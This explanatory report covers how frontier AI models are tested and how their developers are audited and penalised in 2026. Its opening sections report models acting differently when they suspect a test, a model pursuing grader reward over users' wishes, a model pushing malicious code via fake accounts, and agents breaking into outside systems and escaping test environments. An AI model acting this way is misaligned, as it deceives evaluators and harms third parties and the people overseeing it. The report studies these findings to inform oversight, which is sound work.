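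Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers and outside testers not to dismiss bad behaviour when a model says it believes everything is simulated, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when the people were real. Good behaviour is little reassurance if the model behaves well because it suspects a safety test. Testers should therefore give more weight to bad results than to good ones when a model seems to know it is being tested.

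Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often realised they were being evaluated. Repeating the same test can't settle this, because the models would score well either way.

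A model may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

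An outside auditor who doesn't look like an AI company employee may therefore see slightly more typical behaviour than the developer does, but a well-known safety organisation could face the same problem as the developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate a new problem before it happens. Both are right, and records of ordinary use would at least show whether a model that scores well on a test also behaves well outside it.

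### Training that teaches models to please a grader

A model that has learned in training to give graders whatever they reward can distort a test's result even without recognising the test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

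Researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader would reward.

Because these versions had no safety training, the experiment doesn't show how strong the tendency is in the models that companies release. If released models have it too, a high score from an outside grader may partly reflect how well the model predicted what that grader would reward. A second grader with similar preferences would then give a similar score, and their agreement would be weak evidence of how the model treats its users. Testers could check for this as Højmark and colleagues did, by creating situations in which what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants.

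## Standards, auditors and penalties for AI developers in late 2026

After AI models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, developers and governments announced new standards, audits and penalties. By early December, most of the standards and audits were still plans. Several penalties were already law, but no government appears to have fined a leading AI developer under them.

### A standards body planned by three competitors

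Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (the most capable models). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would write the rules on how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and on how outside auditors qualify, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

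The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and in July proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, to test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. He expected the funding to "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Industry funding doesn't necessarily make inspectors lenient, since nuclear operators pay for theirs. But if three companies shared the cost equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a third by leaving.

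The SEC oversees FINRA. The AI companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Theory predicts that an industry body without a supervisor will investigate its members less than the public would want.

Most brokers also have to belong to FINRA, but the reported plan would not stop an AI developer from refusing to join or from leaving after a bad test result. Expulsion would then hurt a company only if its customers, insurers or regulators insisted on membership.

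### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Even a sensible rule can favour large companies. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year for an audit. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The large companies could sincerely support the rule and still benefit if small rivals left the market.

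One reply is to apply the expensive duties only to large developers. New York's law on frontier AI sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, at which the same audit would cost 4% of revenue. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) similarly argues that expectations should match the risks, so that smaller firms can afford to take part. But a small company with a very dangerous model would escape the duties. Large developers also have a respectable reason to want common rules, since careless rivals can damage the reputation they share.

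These replies address the cost of the rules but not who writes them. A body run by three companies could also write rules that are too weak, which would suit its members just as well. Government review would help with both problems and might ease antitrust worries about competitors agreeing on how to behave. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Gomez's objection is therefore stronger against the current plan than against the original one.

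### Who sets the pass mark in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in 2025 explains in more detail how they can do this. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

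Independent people therefore wrote the procedure, but they let the developers set much of the pass mark. Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels and explains which it considers acceptable. The Commission can challenge that explanation, so companies have less freedom to set their own pass mark in Europe than in the United States. Even so, two companies could follow the same code and stop at different levels of risk.

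California and New York leave developers more freedom. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither sets the test score at which a company must hold back a model. The laws turn a voluntary promise into a public document that a court can read. If a company writes a lax framework and follows it, readers can see that it is lax, but publishing it does not make it stricter.

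### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

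*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of safeguards. Each company must have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.

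The auditor assesses whether these controls "are operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but the company decides what is intended. If it sets up a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests and the filter does so, an auditor could correctly report that it works. Certification of American chemical companies had the same weakness and no discernible effect on their average emissions.

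The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Each will form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). There is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

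A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could be harmless if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. But the company might ask the auditor to help write the standards, and Desai warns that a firm that helped design controls may not judge them objectively.

#### Who picks, who pays and who reads the result

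The companies agreed to "hire" their auditors, so each will choose and presumably pay its own. When polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported far fewer readings over the legal limit than independent checks found. The accord does not provide for random assignment of auditors, payment from a common fund or back-checks of their work. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the published terms do not require the company to show them to anyone else.

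Desai points out that the terms also don't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Anyone can check these gaps by reading the accord. Her proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, warrant more caution because she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain business if the rules excluded less established competitors.

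The auditor's access is just as open. Tom Wheeler makes this his main criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Suppose that a developer has 20 safety controls and that four of them don't work. If the developer knows which four and lets the auditor examine ten others, the auditor will find no failures and can say so truthfully. If the auditor chose ten at random, the probability of missing all four would be

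(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 0.043.

It would then have a 96% chance of examining at least one broken control, but it would still have to recognise the fault.

Some newer audits examine how AI systems behave as well as a company's procedures. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The accord would allow this kind of audit, but also a much weaker one.

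Despite these gaps, the accord could do some good. Directors who receive a written warning from an outside auditor will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. For now, Trump opposes federal legislation and says AI companies should police themselves, so the threat of a federal law is weak.

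*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, will be the main channel between the companies and the government's AI task force. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill advised the oil industry to keep safety inspection separate from its lobbying group. The same separation would be sensible for AI developers if the Forum ever gained a role in judging its members.

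### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed more intrusive monitoring. Every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, the same ongoing access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products.

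Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access without waiting for its competitors, and Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei justified the decision by pointing to a weakness in Anthropic's own reporting. Its system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote, a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

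Earlier experience suggests this access is worth having. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found ways around its monitoring software that nobody could have found from a finished report.

Evaluators risk coming to see the company's problems as its employees do. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

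The size of this effect is hard to predict. In the supply-chain audits, teams that included a returning auditor recorded only 4% fewer violations, but those auditors had made brief visits, and an evaluator inside an AI company might stay for months. However, Chiodo himself says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Working closely with a company's staff may therefore make an evaluator both better informed and more lenient. Rotating evaluators regularly could limit the leniency, but some knowledge would be lost with each change.

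Amodei compares the proposal to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and a bank can't replace a supervisor it dislikes. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw or look for friendlier evaluators. It is unclear who will pay the evaluators.

#### The right to publish

Unlike the accord's auditors, Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

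Some redaction is unavoidable, since a full report could teach readers how to break into Anthropic's systems. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report, it read what Anthropic had withheld and told the public that this material would not have added much. This seems a reasonable compromise. The right to redact is much less dangerous when an evaluator can do this and can also complain publicly if a redaction hides something important.

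Finding evaluators may be harder than agreeing on their rights. There is still no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit, and Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. The people who could do this work are often the ones AI companies most want to hire, and evaluators who hope for a job at the company they are evaluating have another reason to soften their criticism.

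A legal duty would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. Amodei (2026) sets out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include testing, auditing and evaluators with employee-like access, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). That would be closer to bank supervision because the companies could not choose the evaluators, though the evaluators could still become friends with company staff.

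### Audits required by law and tests carried out in secret

Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The value of these audits will depend partly on who appoints the auditor and whether the auditor tests models or only reads about procedures.

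An annual audit is also better suited to checking how a company decides whether to release a model than to testing the model itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so a yearly test of one model would soon be out of date. A company's method for making release decisions changes more slowly, and an auditor could check each year whether the company had followed it.

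Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, developers can give the American government access to a model for up to 30 days before release so that it can examine the model. A group led by the National Security Agency develops the process. The government has no commercial interest in a good result, and its specialists may know about threats unknown to any company.

But outsiders can't see what the process involves. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret and has not published the criteria for which models it covers. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been assessing models, to stop publishing its reports. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified but argues that the government could still publish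 how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. Without that information, customers learn almost nothing from hearing that a model went through the review, because they don't know whether any model has ever failed.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of the arrangements already in force, this is the closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat, because the developer does not choose the examiner and the Commission can penalize the developer. It is not yet clear how often the Commission will use this power or how much it will publish.

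### Fines that exist on paper

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

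New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

Legal penalties for companies that break their own frameworks are an improvement on voluntary promises, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to make the frameworks vaguer. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to "test every model for 200 hours before release." Readers can check whether a company's framework has become vaguer by comparing it with the previous version.

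The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it may not cover break-ins like those of 2026, in which nobody was hurt. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed theirs even though the law may not have required it.

The European penalties are far larger. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's sale (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption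 covers such tests. If they are right, a company could face no European penalty for an accident during testing, even if it would be liable for the same accident after release.

#### What a $1 million fine can deter

Misreporting pays when the gain, *G*, exceeds the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, *p* × *F*. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion makes a misleading statement about a failed safety test, which lets it release a model a month early and earn an extra $20 million. Assume that California has a 20% chance of discovering this and winning the maximum fine for one violation, and that the company loses nothing else. The expected penalty is

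*p* × *F* = 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000,

so the company comes out $19.8 million ahead on average. Better monitoring could not change the result by itself. Even if California caught every such statement, the company would pay $1 million and keep $19 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to make the statement unprofitable.

The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion. At the same 20% chance, the expected penalty would be $240 million, more than enough to deter the misleading statement. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine of a twentieth of that, $60 million, the expected penalty would fall to $12 million and the misleading statement would be profitable again. Europe's record with carmakers also gives reason to doubt enforcement. More than three years after the Volkswagen scandal broke,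 no EU country had penalised a carmaker for breaching the type-approval rules.

The assumption that the company loses nothing else is clearly too pessimistic. A company proven to have lied about safety could lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators, and these losses could easily exceed $20 million. In that case, the public investigation leading to a $1 million fine would matter more than the fine itself. The calculation also covers only false statements, so it leaves out a company's choice of an easy test.

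### When the government took models off the market

The most expensive sanction so far came from export controls rather than an AI safety law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, a restriction that De Mooy says lasted two weeks.

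Withdrawing a product can cost much more than a fine. If the two models had brought in $50 million a day, for example, 19 days without them would have cost $950 million. The episode shows that the American government can stop a release even though the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

A heavy penalty encourages honest reporting only if dishonest companies are more likely to suffer it. If *p*₁ is the chance of a shutdown for a company that misreports and *p*₂ the chance for one that reports honestly, the expected cost of misreporting is

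(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *F*.

If honest and dishonest developers each have a 5% chance of losing $950 million, the threat of that loss gives them no incentive to be honest. The result could be worse if developers thought that admitting to a dangerous capability made a shutdown more likely. Suppose the chance of the loss was 10% for a company that reported the capability and 5% for one that hid it. The honest company would then lose $47.5 million more on average.

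Nobody outside the government can work out these chances, because it has published no criteria. De Mooy proposes published thresholds, a time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal. These would protect developers from arbitrary decisions and make the threat of a penalty more useful, since a company can only deliberately avoid a penalty if it knows what triggers one. Keeping the tests secret might make sense, but that doesn't justify hiding the rule for penalties.

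### Private lawsuits

The White House accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but people who are harmed can still sue. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco. They accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the company can't use its models' autonomy as a defense.

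Lawsuits could press developers to protect strangers whose systems an AI agent might attack, which customers have little reason to do. A court can make the developer pay those strangers damages, which aren't capped at $1 million. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. If a developer sells shares to the public and misleads its shareholders about safety, they also have grounds to sue.

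The unpredictability of lawsuits limits their effect. It is not yet clear which laws apply to harm by autonomous agents, and a case can take years. Plaintiffs also have to show that the company harmed them, which is difficult when the harm is a small increase in everyone's risk. A developer that expects a lawsuit after every disclosure may search its records less thoroughly. Anthropic's review of 481 million transcripts was voluntary, and its lawyers could reasonably have advised against it. A legal duty to search and report would make it harder for developers to justify not searching, which is one reason lawsuits work better alongside regulation than in place of it.

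### How the arrangements compare

In other industries, outside checks were most effective when the firm did not choose the checker and a bad result had consequences for the firm. Publishing the findings also helped outsiders notice when a scheme was failing. The table shows which of these features the AI arrangements had in early December 2026. "Unknown" marks points that companies or governments have not publicly settled, or that published summaries leave unclear.

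| Arrangement | Who sets the pass mark | Who chooses the checker | Are findings public? | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | The company, which presumably pays too | Not required | No formal penalty |
| Standards Authority (planned) | The industry body | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic; who pays is unknown | Yes, with redactions | Bad publicity |
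| California and New York laws | Each company | No outside audit required | Safety frameworks are | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU AI Act | Each company, subject to challenge by the Commission | The Commission, for its own evaluations | Partly | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or restricted sales |
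| US review before release | Unknown | The government | No | Unknown, though the government has used export controls to withdraw models |
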